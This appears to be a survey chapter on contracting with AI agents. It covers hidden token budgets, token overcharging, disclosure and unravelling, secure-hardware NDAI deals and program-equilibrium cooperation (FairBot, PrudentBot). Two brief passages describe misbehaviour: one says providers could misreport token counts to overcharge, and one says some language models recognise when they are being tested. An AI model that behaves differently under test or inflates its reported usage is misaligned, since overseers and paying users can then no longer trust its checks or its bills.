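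The verifiable result must also be more likely after the desired action than after any other. If careful and careless work lead to nearly the same results, the gap between the two payments has to be very large, and the payment after a failure may have to be negative. Edlin and Hermalin warn that a court might treat a negative payment as an invalid penalty. Finally, the principal has to see what really happened. If the research firm can forge its logs, it can do careless work and still collect 16. Fudenberg and Tirole (1990) proved in *Moral Hazard and Renegotiation in Agency Contracts* that the prospect of renegotiation weakens incentives when the principal does not see the action at all.

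### Hidden models and hidden token budgets

The base example treats effort as a choice between two levels. In *Contracting for LLM Delegation*, Nanda Kishore Sreenivas and Kate Larson instead treat effort as a hidden choice of model and token budget, and work out what the contractor will choose if it is paid a share of the result's value.

They assume that a model's accuracy, in per cent, depends on the number of tokens x as follows:

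q(x) = M(1 − e^(−kx))

M is the highest accuracy the model can reach, and k determines how quickly accuracy approaches M. Each token costs c, measured in units where one percentage point of accuracy is worth 1 to the principal. If the contractor receives a share α of the value, its profit is αq(x) − cx.

The contractor adds tokens until the next one costs as much as it brings in, which happens when αMke^(−kx) = c. Accuracy rises fastest at the start, by Mk per token, so the contractor will not spend anything unless αMk is greater than c. The smallest share that gets it to start is therefore

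τ = c / (Mk)

Sreenivas and Larson call this the activation threshold. For any larger share, the contractor spends (1/k) ln(α/τ) tokens and reaches an accuracy of M(1 − τ/α). The principal keeps

(1 − α)M(1 − τ/α) = M(1 + τ − α − τ/α)

Giving the agent a larger share, α, gets the principal better work but leaves her less of its value. Her gain is greatest when τ/α² = 1, so the best share is √τ.

Suppose one model has a ceiling of 80 and τ = 0.04. The best share is then 0.2. The last row of the table shows what happens if the principal can verify the model and the token count, and pays the contractor exactly what the efficient number of tokens costs.

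| Illustration: contractor's share | Tokens, as a share of the efficient number | Accuracy | Principal's gain | Contractor's gain | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 28% | 48.0 | 43.2 | 1.9 | 45.1 |
| 0.2 | 50% | 64.0 | 51.2 | 7.65 | 58.85 |
| 0.4 | 72% | 72.0 | 43.2 | 21.4 | 64.6 |
| Tokens verified, cost repaid | 100% | 76.8 | 66.5 | 0 | 66.5 |

Under this curve, the best share always leads the contractor to use half the efficient number of tokens, whatever the values of M and τ. The principal still gets 64 of a possible 76.8 points, because later tokens add less than earlier ones. Verification could raise her gain from 51.2 to 66.5, so it is worth up to 15.3 to her. Half of that is surplus that was lost because effort was hidden, and the other half is profit that the contractor loses. Sreenivas and Larson show that this split is always even for this curve, though not in general.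 If the contractor could afford an up-front fee, a share of 1 would produce the same total of 66.5 without verification.

Suppose the contractor can also use a cheaper model with a ceiling of 60 and τ = 0.02. At a share of 0.2, its profit is 8.04 with the cheaper model and 7.65 with the better one, so it uses the cheaper one. It switches to the better model once its share reaches about 0.236, the switching threshold.

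A small mistake in the contract can therefore substantially reduce what the principal keeps. She keeps 42.0 if she offers a share of 0.235, just below the threshold, and 50.8 if she offers 0.236. If she is unsure where the threshold lies, she loses much less by offering slightly too much than by offering slightly too little.

In the same example, if the principal could verify the model but not the tokens, she could insist on the better model, go back to a share of 0.2 and keep 51.2, a gain of only 0.4. Verifying the token count as well would add 15.3. With other numbers, checking the model could matter much more, especially if the switching threshold were far above the share she would otherwise offer. But although most available tests look for a substituted model, a principal shouldn't assume that knowing the model solves most of the problem.

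Sreenivas and Larson fitted the curve to six small open-weight models on competition mathematics and on multiple-choice questions from many subjects. To get a close fit, they had to add an initial stretch in which the model uses tokens without reaching any answer. On the mathematics problems, this stretch was 134 tokens for the smallest Llama model and about 1,000 for two DeepSeek models that reason at length before answering. These initial tokens don't change how many further tokens are worth buying, but the contractor needs a larger share before it will use the model at all.

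The next experiment tested whether a simple learning program would find the thresholds by trial and error. In each of 2,000 rounds, the program was given a random share, chose a model and a token budget, and received its profit on 16 questions as feedback. For the two Llama models on mathematics, it learned to switch at a share of 0.41, against a predicted 0.37. Most of the other thresholds it learned were also within about 15% of the prediction. A second program, which played the principal against an already trained contractor, learned to offer a share close to the best one.

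These experiments test whether the contractor's problem can be learned. They provide less evidence about where thresholds lie in real markets, because Sreenivas and Larson set the token prices themselves and chose most of them so that a switch would occur. In one pairing, the program did not choose the stronger model at any share, because the extra accuracy was not worth its cost at those prices.

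In a further test, three larger language models made the contractor's choices, with instructions to maximise profit and a record of the last 20 rounds. All three chose the better model more often as the share rose, but used too few tokens to maximise profit. This was a small test on one pair of models. If the pattern holds more widely, a principal whose contractor lets a language model set its token budgets may get even less effort than the theory predicts.

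### What a token count leaves out

A principal might pay for each token to keep a contractor from using too few, but a contractor that earns a margin on every token gains by using too many.

The software's default settings can also reflect what the provider gains. According to *Teaming Up with AI* (2026), changes to how Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, decides how much to think made it more frugal, which increased the payment left over after costs. The paper concedes that this view of AI agents partly conflates them with their providers. That matters little here, since the contractor is the one that gets paid.

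A provider that charges by the token can also misreport the count. Artola Velasco, Tsirtsis and colleagues point out in *Is Your LLM Overcharging You?* (2025) that the same text can be divided into tokens in several ways. If a model produces the word "Damascus" as two tokens, the provider could report four and charge twice as much, and the user would see the same word either way.

Artola Velasco and colleagues considered making providers reveal the probabilities from which the model picked each token, so that users could challenge an implausible division of the text into tokens. Under this rule, finding the plausible division with the most tokens is computationally hard. But they wrote a fast program that finds a plausible division with extra tokens often enough to be profitable, so disclosure alone does not remove the incentive to overcharge.

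They propose charging by the character, and prove that a provider has no reason to misreport how a text was divided into tokens only if each token's price is proportional to the number of characters in it. A provider can set the price per character so that its average margin stays the same. Charging by the character removes the gain from misreporting how a given text was divided, but the provider still earns more from a long answer than from a short one.

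Even an accurate token count does not show whether the tokens helped. In *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?*, Bai, Huang and colleagues (2026) had eight models attempt each of 500 software repairs four times. On the same repair, the most expensive run typically used about twice as many tokens as the cheapest, and in extreme cases 30 times as many. Accuracy rose slightly from the cheapest run to the second cheapest, then levelled off. In the expensive runs, the agents more often reopened and re-edited the same files.

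Cutting the token budget could still do harm. An agent that gets lost uses more tokens and is also more likely to fail, so high token use may be partly a symptom of a bad run. But a contract requiring a minimum number of tokens would treat an agent that uses them without making progress as diligent.

The results also qualify Sreenivas and Larson's curve, on which more tokens always help. Sreenivas and Larson gave each model a large token budget and counted the correct answers it had finished by each point in that budget. This count can never fall, so the curve could not have shown any harm from extra tokens.

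A contract that specifies a token budget would be hard to write because token use is hard to predict. When Bai and colleagues asked models to predict their own token use, the predictions had a correlation of at most 0.39 with actual use, and every model underestimated. Human experts' difficulty ratings also predicted token use only weakly. A budget that suits the average supplier may be far too small for one with a complicated ownership structure.

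Suppose that, in the base example, the research firm's cost of 3 consists of 2 for tokens and 1 for access to a paid sanctions database. The manufacturer can verify the tokens but not the database. If she pays a flat 3 for the full token count, the firm can skip the database and save 1 by having its AI agent use the tokens to reread the same free search results. The job then succeeds half the time, and she keeps 0.5 × 20 − 3 = 7. Without any verification, she could have paid nothing and kept 10.

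The manufacturer does much better if she combines the token check with pay by result. Suppose the firm must show the full token count to collect anything, and then receives 3.67 after a success and 0.33 after a failure. Using the database raises the firm's expected pay by 0.3 × 3.33 = 1, exactly what the database costs. Its expected pay is 3, which covers its costs and leaves no rent, so the manufacturer keeps 13, minus the cost of the check.

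| Illustration: part of the cost of 3 that stays hidden | Expected pay needed for high effort | Principal's gain |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.00 | 13.00 |
| 1 | 3.00 | 13.00 |
| 2 | 5.33 | 10.67 |
| 3 | 8.00 | 8.00 |

Here the rent disappears as long as the hidden part is no more than 1.125, and high effort remains worth buying up to 2.25. The principal can therefore verify the expensive, easily measured part of the work and use a modest bonus for success to motivate the rest. *From Token-Max to Outcome-Max* (2026) takes a related approach, combining payment for outcomes with liability for defects, which could help when mistakes are discovered only after the contractor has collected its bonus.

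## Revealing private costs and knowledge

A principal who can verify every token still has to agree on a price with a contractor that knows more about the job than she does. Some of what the research firm knows is in the program. An inspector can read the firm's lowest acceptable fee in the AI agent's instructions and test how well the agent handles Turkish filings.

The AI agent's program doesn't contain the firm's cloud bill, so inspecting the program won't reveal that cost. An inspection will reveal the firm's results from last month's job for another client only if the firm has loaded them into the agent's memory, and a firm that expects an inspection can keep them somewhere else.

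A number in the instructions can also mislead. Suppose the firm instructs its AI agent to refuse any fee below 6. The manufacturer can read this and know what the agent will do, but the job may cost the firm only 2. A firm that expects the manufacturer to read its instructions has a strong incentive to write 6 anyway. To learn the real cost, the manufacturer needs evidence from outside the program, such as an invoice signed by the cloud provider.

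### What a hidden cost does to the price

Suppose the principal can verify effort, and careful work costs the contractor either 2 or 6, with equal probability. Only the contractor knows which. The principal makes one take-it-or-leave-it offer.

If the task is worth 9 to her, an offer of 6 always succeeds and leaves her with 3. An offer of 2 succeeds half the time and leaves her with 0.5 × 7 = 3.5 on average. She therefore offers 2 and loses the trade with a high-cost contractor, which would have created a surplus of 3. If she knew the cost, she would offer exactly that and keep 0.5 × 7 + 0.5 × 3 = 5 on average.

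If the task is worth 11, the principal expects to gain 4.5 from an offer of 2 and 5 from an offer of 6, so she offers 6. The trade always happens, and a low-cost contractor earns 4 more than its cost, which makes the expected rent 2. Disclosure here would only move that rent to the principal, without creating new surplus.

| Illustration: value of the task | Principal's best offer | Principal's gain | Contractor's expected rent | Total | Principal's gain if she knows the cost |
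|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 2 | 3.5 | 0 | 3.5 | 5 |
| 11 | 6 | 5 | 2 | 7 | 7 |

She switches from the low offer to the high one once the task is worth 10. Hidden costs therefore destroy surplus only if the value lies between 6 and 10, since below 6 a high-cost contractor should not do the job anyway.

The principal cannot learn a contractor's cost by asking, since one with a cost of 2 would claim 6. Having a second contractor compete for the job helps more. Suppose the job is worth 9 to her and the two contractors' costs are independent. If she offers 2 to both, both refuse only a quarter of the time, so she keeps 5.25 on average, compared with 6 if she knew their costs. Learning their costs is therefore worth 0.75 to her, down from 1.5 with one contractor.

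### Silence as bad news

In 1981, Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each argued that a buyer may not need to force a seller to reveal what it can prove. If good sellers gain by proving their quality, the buyer will infer that a seller who stays silent probably has low quality.

Suppose AI agents succeed at a job with probability 0.5, 0.6, 0.7, 0.8 or 0.9, all equally common, and a success is worth 20. Principals compete for agents, so each agent's fee equals the expected value of its work. If no agent proved its success rate, principals would assume the average of 0.7 and pay 14. Agents at 0.8 and 0.9 therefore prove their rates to get 16 and 18. Principals then assume that the remaining agents average 0.6 and pay them 12, which gives agents at 0.7 a reason to prove their rate, and then those at 0.6. This process, which economists call unravelling, leaves only the agents at 0.5 with nothing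 to gain from proof, and principals can infer their rate from the lack of it.

Milgrom (2008), in *What the Seller Won't Tell You*, later considered a salesman whose chart shows that one furnace has a lower lifetime cost. A buyer who knows the argument will ask which costs the chart leaves out.

Unravelling breaks down if some contractors cannot prove anything. Suppose half the contractors at every level lack records. A silent contractor may then be good but undocumented, so principals take silence to mean an average success rate of about 0.66. Documented contractors at 0.5 and 0.6 now prefer to stay silent and earn about 13.1. *Persuasion under Second-Order Uncertainty* makes a related point about a buyer who is unsure what the seller knows. For example, the research firm may say nothing about Turkish filings because it has never tested its AI agent on them.

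The cost of proof also affects who provides it. If an audit costs 2.5, contractors at 0.8 and 0.9 still pay for one, but those at 0.5 and 0.6 don't. The contractor at 0.7 may or may not, depending on what principals infer when a contractor provides no proof.

Contractors with low costs want to hide them, and the principal can use this. When the task is worth 11, she could commit to paying 6.10 to anyone who proves a cost of 6 and offer 2 to everyone else. High-cost contractors then show their invoices to earn the extra 0.10, so any contractor who stays silent must have a low cost, and she keeps 6.95 instead of 5. If only half of the high-cost contractors can prove their cost, the others reject her offer of 2. She still keeps about 5.7, which is more than 5, but total surplus falls from 7 to 5.75.

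### Why a contractor may refuse

A contractor has good reason not to reveal its cost if the principal can't infer it from the contractor's silence. When the task is worth 11, a contractor with a cost of 2 loses 4 by revealing it, because the principal then offers only 2. The loss can continue on later jobs, since a principal who knows the cost will offer 2 again next month.

The principal runs the same risk. If her purchasing AI agent has instructions to pay up to 11, and a contractor that can make the final offer reads them, the contractor will ask for 11. If two AI agents show each other their code before agreeing on a price, whichever side makes the last offer gets the gains from the trade.

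An idea carries a different risk, which Kenneth Arrow described in 1962. A buyer wants to see an idea before paying for it, but once she has seen it she has no need to pay. *NDAI* (Stephenson, Miller and colleagues, 2025) cites a study of 1,600 start-ups seeking funding, which suggests that many deals never form because founders fear imitation. A contractor's program can carry the same risk, since a manufacturer that reads the research firm's prompts, search order and list of sources may be able to run the check itself next time. An auditor can inspect the program without showing it to the client, but then the contractor has to trust the auditor.

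### Disclosure on conditions

Code might let a contractor reveal a fact only to someone who has already committed not to exploit it. Starting with commitments alone makes it easier to see what such disclosure adds.

Forges worked out that case in *A folk theorem for Bayesian games with commitment* (2013). Her players know things that others don't and cannot prove them, but they can bind themselves to actions that depend on one another's commitments. She proved that they can reach exactly those outcomes that satisfy three conditions:

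- some joint plan of action produces the outcome (it is feasible);
- each player, given what it privately knows, does at least as well as it could if the others did their worst to it (the outcome is individually rational);
- nobody would gain by pretending to know something else or to have a different cost (the outcome is incentive compatible).

When the task is worth 9, commitment is enough to make every trade happen, because the contractor can bind itself to refuse anything below 6. But a low-cost contractor will claim whichever cost earns the higher fee, so the fee has to be at least 6 for both costs. The principal then keeps at most 3, less than the 3.5 she gets on average by offering 2 and sometimes losing the trade.

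If both sides have private information, commitment may not secure every worthwhile trade, whatever the payments. Suppose the task is worth 3 or 7 to the principal and costs the contractor 2 or 6, all equally likely and independent. Three of the four combinations are worth trading, and the average surplus is 1.75. A contractor with a cost of 2 could claim 6 and still trade half the time, earning 4 more each time than a contractor whose cost really is 6. Since the contractor with a cost of 6 must at least break even, the one with a cost of 2 must earn at least 2 on average to report honestly. A principal with a value of 7 must also earn at least 2, for the same reason. Each of these cases comes up half the time, so the two sides together must earn at least 2 on average, which is more than the whole surplus. Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved a general version of this result in 1983.

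DiGiovanni and Clifton (2023), in *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure*, extend Forges's setting by letting players prove their private facts. Each side submits a program that determines what that side does and reveals, depending on the other side's program. If both submit the agreed program, each reveals its private facts and carries out its part. If one side submits anything else, the other reveals nothing to it and punishes it, which in a sale can mean refusing to trade. They prove that the players can then reach every outcome that is feasible and individually rational, whether or not it is incentive compatible. In the example with two secrets, the two sides can make all three worthwhile trades and share the full 1.75.

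The theorem assumes that a player can prove its private facts and cannot fake them. The programs must be binding, and each player must be able to recognise what the other has committed to. The players also start with the same beliefs about how likely each fact is, and they share a source of random numbers in case the plan requires random choices.

The result also shows only that good outcomes are possible. In the sales example, refusing to trade is also an equilibrium, since neither side can gain by being the only one to offer a trade. DiGiovanni and Clifton acknowledge that players would need to coordinate on one of many outcomes, and that independently trained AI systems may not understand each other's commitments.

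In their example of plain disclosure failing, two countries are on the verge of war over a territory. Country 1 proposes a split, and country 2 accepts it or fights. Country 1 doesn't know whether country 2's army is strong. Inspectors could find out, but they would also discover a weak point that country 1 could attack.

Suppose the territory is worth 1 and war costs each side 0.1. Country 2 wins with probability 0.7 if it is strong and 0.3 if it is weak. If country 1 thinks the chance that country 2 is strong is below two in three, its best offer is 0.2, which only a weak country 2 accepts. A strong country 2 fights and gets 0.7 − 0.1 = 0.6 on average. If a strong country 2 let the inspectors in, country 1 would offer 0.6, which is no better than war, and then attack the weak point as well. So country 2 keeps the inspectors out, and the two countries waste a total of 0.2 on fighting.

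With conditional disclosure, country 2 admits the inspectors only if country 1's program commits it to offering 0.7 and leaving the weak point alone. A strong country 2 then gets 0.7 instead of 0.6, and country 1 gets 0.3 instead of 0.2. The research firm is in country 2's position if it can prove its cost only by opening accounts that also list its clients.

Plain disclosure may be a simpler remedy. In an earlier version of the paper, *Commitment games with conditional information revelation* (2022), DiGiovanni and Clifton show that it is enough in this example if country 2 can display its army without exposing the weak point. A contractor should therefore keep facts it may want to prove and facts it needs to protect in separate files. This is difficult when both are somewhere in a neural network's weights.

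Partial disclosure doesn't always suffice. The earlier version also discusses a contest in which both firms pay their bids, win or lose. Two research firms that each prepare an unpaid trial to win one contract are in roughly this situation. Each firm knows only its own value for the contract, which is between 0 and 1. In one equilibrium, neither reveals its value, and their combined spending averages 1/3, half the contract's average value to the firm that values it more. If both can commit to revealing their values and letting the firm with the higher value win with a token bid, they avoid almost all of this spending.

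A client that reads the contractor's code to check its commitments may also learn the contractor's secrets. DiGiovanni and Clifton suggest keeping strategy and private facts in separate modules, or using a sealed environment where copies of the AI agents read each other's full code and report only their decisions. They also construct programs that can cooperate with programs other than exact copies of themselves. These programs sometimes cooperate unconditionally, which a cheat can exploit. If they do so 1% of the time, the paper's bound limits the cheat's gain to about 2% of the largest possible payoff.

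### Selling an idea inside secure hardware

Stephenson and colleagues apply a sealed environment to Arrow's problem. The name of their scheme, the NDAI agreement, joins "NDA", for non-disclosure agreement, to "AI". Suppose the research firm has invented a way to match company names across alphabets. It is worth 100 if the manufacturer invests in it and 40 if the firm develops it alone. Without protection, the firm shows nothing, and the two lose a possible gain of 60. An NDAI agreement works like this:

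1. Both sides agree to delegate the negotiation to AI agents that run inside protected hardware, and attestation shows each side which programs are running.
2. The manufacturer gives its AI agent a budget, and the research firm gives its AI agent the idea.
3. The firm's AI agent shows the idea to the manufacturer's, which judges what it is worth.
4. The two agents bargain over a price.
5. If both accept, the hardware releases the idea to the manufacturer and the payment to the firm at the same moment. If either declines, it deletes everything.

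If the AI agents split the gain equally, the price is 40 + 30 = 70. In general, the seller receives (1 + a)/2 of the value, where a is the fraction of that value it could have earned alone.

A zero-knowledge proof could show that an invention has some property without revealing the invention, but the buyer has to know which properties to ask about. Stephenson and colleagues imagine a buyer who wants a forklift, gets proof that the product lifts 10,000 pounds on very little petrol, and receives an elephant. The proof can also reveal too much, since a rival who learns that something is possible knows where to look. An AI agent that sees the whole invention avoids both problems.

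The hardware may fail, so Stephenson and colleagues divide the secret among several providers, of which any k could reconstruct it together. Let ω be the value of the idea, p the chance that someone detects a conspiracy of k providers, and C the penalty. Conspiring does not pay if

(1 − p)ω/k ≤ pC

so the arrangement can protect ideas worth up to kpC/(1 − p). In their example, three of five providers have to conspire. The chance of detecting a single breach is 0.5%, and they assume that a joint breach is much more conspicuous, which raises p to 4.4%. They take C to be $7.5 billion, roughly the value of one provider's entire future business in secure computing. The limit is then about $1 billion.

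They call these assumptions somewhat ad hoc, and the result is sensitive to them. If the chances of detecting the three breaches were independent, p would be 1.5% and the limit about $340 million. The calculation also covers only providers with a business to lose. An outside attacker who finds a flaw in the chips has no such reason to hold back. A seller whose idea is worth more than the limit would reveal only part of it.

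The AI agents may also make mistakes. In the model, the seller's agent rejects any offer below its agreed share, and the buyer's budget limits how much her agent can overpay. The buyer's agent gets one attempt and is equally likely to offer too much or too little, so half of all deals fail. Suppose ideas are worth anything from 0 to 1 and the seller's share is 60%. Without a budget limit, the buyer stops gaining once errors reach 0.4, but a limit of 0.6 raises that threshold to 0.6.

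If the seller's share is one half and errors run up to 1 in either direction, Stephenson and colleagues' formula gives the buyer an expected gain of about 0.02, compared with 0.25 if her agent makes no errors. She would still take part, but this result is less encouraging than their conclusion that even badly flawed agents preserve most of the gains. Letting the agents try again after a rejected offer might recover many of the lost deals.

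The scheme works better for ideas than for costs. The manufacturer's AI agent can study a name-matching method and test it on examples, but the agents can't verify a cost without the signed invoice. If the research firm enters a cost of 6 when its true cost is 2, the hardware will keep the false number secret just as it would the true one. The price can also reveal the cost. When the task is worth 9 and the agents split the gain equally, the price is 5.5 for a cost of 2 and 7.5 for a cost of 6, so a manufacturer that pays 5.5 can work out that the cost is 2 and use that in its next offer.

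### Forgetting on purpose

The manufacturer could promise to forget the firm's cost after the job. A person cannot make this promise convincingly, but an AI agent can read a secret inside protected hardware, report a decision and have the hardware delete everything else. *Conditional Recall* (Schlegel and Sun, 2025) studies such promises by imagining a pill that erases chosen memories and lets others verify that someone has taken it.

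In one of their examples, which they credit to Wei Dai, a seller meets the same customer on two days. The customer would pay up to the same amount each day, and the seller knows only that this amount lies between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely. If the seller remembers the first day, a customer who buys then can expect a higher price on the second. The seller charges 0.3 on the first day, and only customers who would pay at least 0.6 buy. On the second day the seller charges them 0.6 and everyone else 0.3, and earns 0.45 on average over the two days. If the seller forgets the first day, it charges 0.5 both times and earns an average of 0.5 in total.

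So the seller gains by forgetting purchase histories, because customers no longer have a reason to hide what they would pay. But the customers' average gain falls from 0.325 to 0.25, and the total gain falls slightly, from 0.775 to 0.75. A contractor's offer to delete a principal's purchase history may therefore leave her worse off.

Schlegel and Sun also apply forgetting to haggling. A carpet seller who would accept $2,000 asks for $10,000, and a buyer who would pay $12,000 offers $4,000. Each pretends to be too stubborn to move, and they waste time until one gives in. If the buyer visibly makes himself unable to remember how long the haggling has lasted, the seller can no longer wear him down by waiting. In the equilibrium that Schlegel and Sun construct, the seller then accepts $4,000 at once. The forgetting ends the delay and also gives the buyer $8,000 of the $10,000 gain from the trade.

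In the supplier check, the most useful promise would be for the manufacturer's AI agent to use the firm's accounts only once, to settle this month's fee, and then delete them. This promise is worthless if the manufacturer can save a copy, so the firm needs evidence that the accounts never left the protected hardware. The firm should also keep the fee from revealing its cost, perhaps by having the hardware settle one total price for several different jobs.

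### Whether language models respond to evidence of security

These schemes assume that an AI agent will reveal its owner's secrets when it is safe and keep them otherwise. Bottazzi and Park (2026), in *Security awareness in LLM agents*, tested ten language models on this. In their earlier experiment, models playing the negotiation game Diplomacy formed fewer and weaker alliances when they had the protections of an NDAI agreement than when they didn't. Bottazzi and Park suspected that the models did not recognise when they were safe.

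In the new experiment, each model acted for an inventor and answered a buyer's question about the invention. Bottazzi and Park varied what the model learned about its surroundings. Another model scored how much each answer revealed, from 0 (nothing) to 1 (everything). The experiment used ten inventions and ran each case five times, for a total of 2,000 runs.

| Evidence given to the inventor's AI agent | Average disclosure |
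|---|---|
| A statement that it is not in protected hardware | 0.303 |
| A statement that it is in protected hardware | 0.445 |
| The same statement, and an attestation check that passes | 0.468 |
| The same statement, and an attestation check that fails | 0.091 |

All ten models revealed 40% to 99% less after a failed check than with the statement alone. After a passed check, seven models revealed more, and Claude Sonnet 4.6's score rose from 0.237 to 0.640. The other three revealed less, and the scores of GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash fell by about 71%.

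None of the models ran in protected hardware, and the check returned a made-up result. A low score may also reflect ordinary caution in a first reply to a stranger, since a negotiator might plan to reveal more later. But the results are still a warning to contractors, because a statement that anyone could type raised average disclosure by 0.142, while proof that it was true added only 0.023.

The research firm can make this judgement with ordinary code on its own server instead of leaving it to the model. The code verifies the attestation and sends the secret only if the check passes, and the firm can then instruct the AI agent in its prompt to show the buyer everything. The firm should still test whether its model follows that instruction, because a model that withholds information when disclosure is safe may lose the sale.

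## Agents that read each other's programs before acting

A contractor's code can withhold a secret until it has checked the other party's program. Payment and work can be made conditional in a similar way. The manufacturer's program could pay only if the research firm's program will do the work, and the research firm's program could do the work only if the manufacturer's program will pay. Each program's decision then depends on the other's, so what they will do is not obvious.

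Suppose the two firms deal only once, with no court to enforce the deal and no reputation at stake. They decide simultaneously whether to go through with it.

| Illustration: manufacturer's gain / firm's gain | Firm does the work | Firm withholds the work |
|---|---|---|
| Manufacturer pays | 3 / 3 | 0 / 5 |
| Manufacturer withholds payment | 5 / 0 | 1 / 1 |

If the firm works, the manufacturer gets 5 by withholding payment and 3 by paying. If the firm doesn't work, the manufacturer gets 1 by withholding payment and 0 by paying. The firm faces the same choice about working, so the firm doesn't work, the manufacturer doesn't pay, and each gets 1 instead of the 3 they would get if the firm worked and the manufacturer paid. This is a prisoner's dilemma. Below, "cooperate" means to pay or to do the work.

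### A program that trusts only its own copy

In 2004, Moshe Tennenholtz studied a version of this game in which each side submits a program instead of choosing an action. Each program receives the other's text and either cooperates or withholds. A pair of programs is a program equilibrium if neither side can gain by submitting a different program while the other side keeps its program the same.

His cooperative program compares the other program's text with its own. It cooperates if the two are identical and withholds otherwise. If both firms submit this program, each gets 3. If one firm switches to a different program, the other firm's program withholds and the firm that switched gets at most 1, so neither has a reason to switch. Because the firms have different jobs, the shared program must pay if it acts for the manufacturer and work if it acts for the research firm.

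*Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) credits earlier papers by Howard and McAfee with the same idea and points out its main weakness, which is that the two programs must match character for character. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) gives the example of a comment, a note in the code that the computer ignores. If the research firm adds one to its copy, the programs no longer match and both sides withhold.

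The firms could instead agree on a list of acceptable programs. But they would have to update the list with every new version, and someone would have to check that each program on it cooperates in return.

Reading each other's programs also doesn't rule out the bad outcome. If the manufacturer submits a program that always withholds, the firm can do no better than to withhold too, so a pair of programs that always withhold is also a program equilibrium.

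### Cooperating on a proof

Barasz and colleagues wanted a program that could recognise a cooperative partner however its code was written. Their FairBot looks for a mathematical proof that the other program will cooperate with it, cooperates if it finds one, and otherwise withholds. As long as the proof system proves only true statements, FairBot never gets the payoff of 0.

When two FairBots meet, the definition looks circular. The manufacturer's program will pay only if it can prove that the firm's program will work, and the firm's program will work only if it can prove that the manufacturer's will pay. One might therefore expect both proof searches to fail.

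In fact both succeed, because of a theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955. Take a proof system that includes ordinary arithmetic, and any statement P. If the system can prove "if P has a proof, then P is true", it can also prove P itself. Here is how the theorem applies:

1. Let P be the statement that both programs cooperate.
2. If P has a proof, each program can find a proof that the other cooperates, and so each will cooperate. This follows from the code, so the system can prove "if P has a proof, then P is true".
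3. By Löb's theorem, the system can prove P.
4. Each program therefore finds the proof it needs, and both cooperate.

*Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) gives a shorter version of the argument for a program that meets its own copy.

The proof of Löb's theorem uses a self-referential sentence L, "if L has a proof, then P is true", which logicians can construct in arithmetic.

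1. Suppose L has a proof. The system can then also prove that L has a proof. Combining this with L gives a proof of P.
2. By assumption, if P has a proof, then P is true. So if L has a proof, P is true.
3. That is exactly what L states, so these steps have proved L.
4. L therefore has a proof, and by step 2, P is true. The system can carry out all these steps itself, so it has proved P.

FairBot can cooperate with programs that aren't exact copies of itself. Barasz and colleagues show that two versions written in different programming languages still cooperate, as do many pairs that use different proof systems. The research firm could therefore add comments to its program without preventing cooperation.

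FairBot also cooperates with a program that always cooperates, and so gets 3 when it could have had 5. Barasz and colleagues consider this a defect and propose PrudentBot, which also requires a proof that the other program would withhold from one that always withholds. PrudentBot cooperates with itself and with FairBot, but withholds from programs that always cooperate. A manufacturer should therefore not submit a program that always cooperates, even if most of the programs it meets seem fair.

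To recognise FairBot as a partner, PrudentBot has to prove that one of FairBot's searches will fail. This is harder than proving that a search will succeed, because it requires assuming that the proof system is consistent. A system that contained a contradiction could prove anything. No system of this kind can prove its own consistency, so PrudentBot uses a stronger one for this second check.

### Searches with a limit

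A real program cannot search for proofs forever. *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs* (Critch, Dennis and Russell, 2022) studies programs that stop after checking every proof of up to k characters. One of them, much like FairBot, cooperates only if it finds a proof that the other program will cooperate. If k is large enough, it cooperates with a copy of itself.

A program can instead cooperate unless it finds a proof of at most k characters that the other will withhold. If k is too low, this program is easy to exploit. With k = 10, it cooperates even with a program that always withholds, because no proof is that short. With k at a billion, or about 200,000 pages, it finds the proof and withholds.

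With a high limit, however, two of these generous programs fail to cooperate when they meet. By Löb's theorem, each finds a proof that the other will withhold, so both withhold and get 1. Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026), in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, settle what happens when the generous program meets the strict one, a question that Critch and colleagues had left open. In the proof system they use, the generous program always cooperates and the strict one always withholds, so in the supplier exchange they would get 0 and 5 respectively. A firm choosing between these two rules should use "withhold unless there is proof of cooperation".

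These results describe what the programs would do if someone could run them. In Critch and colleagues' version, the programs search for a proof by trying every possible text in alphabetical order. With 100 symbols, there are 10¹⁰⁰ possible texts of 50 characters. Duclaux and colleagues accepted that such searches are impractical and worked out the results by proving theorems about the programs instead of running them. Critch and colleagues expect the results to hold for practical proof software, which uses rules of thumb to search faster.

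### Simulating the other side

A program could also run the other program and copy what it does. But if both do this, the manufacturer's program runs the firm's, which runs the manufacturer's, and so on, and neither finishes.

In 2019, Caspar Oesterheld proposed a way to keep two programs from simulating each other forever. With a small probability, the program cooperates without running the other program. Otherwise, it runs the other program and copies the result. When two such programs meet, one of the nested runs eventually cooperates without starting another, and each run above it copies that answer, so both programs cooperate. If the probability is 5%, each side needs 20 runs on average.

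A program that always withholds can exploit the unconditional cooperation, but it gets 5 in only 5% of cases and 1 in the rest. Its average is 1.2, much less than the 3 it would get by cooperating. With these payoffs, no other program does better than 3 as long as the probability of cooperating without looking is at most one in three. Above that, a program would gain slightly by withholding occasionally.

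*Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (2024) compares the chain of simulations to a repeated game, in which each run responds to the one below it as a player responds to the previous round. It also explains why the method fails with three parties. Each program then has two others to simulate, so if each run has a 5% chance of stopping without simulating, it starts 1.9 new runs on average, which leads to an average of over 600 runs ten levels down.

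Simulation works well for a short program that decides whether to pay, but less well if the manufacturer has to run the research firm's entire job to learn whether the firm would do it properly. It also depends on the other program behaving the same way in a simulation as in the real exchange, and some language models show signs of recognising when they are being tested.

### Almost any division can be an equilibrium

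Kalai, Kalai and colleagues (2010) asked in *A commitment folk theorem* how much conditional commitments could achieve in general. Their simplest example is a divorce in which each spouse may hire a lawyer. A tough lawyer is always aggressive, while a flexible one cooperates only with another flexible lawyer. If both spouses hire flexible lawyers, they cooperate even though they meet only once. Neither gains by switching to a tough lawyer, because the other side's lawyer would then become aggressive.

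A conditional commitment has to refer to the other side's commitment rather than its resulting action, or there may be no consistent outcome. Kalai and colleagues imagine two shops that each advertise a price of $500 and promise to undercut any competitor by $50. No pair of prices can satisfy both promises.

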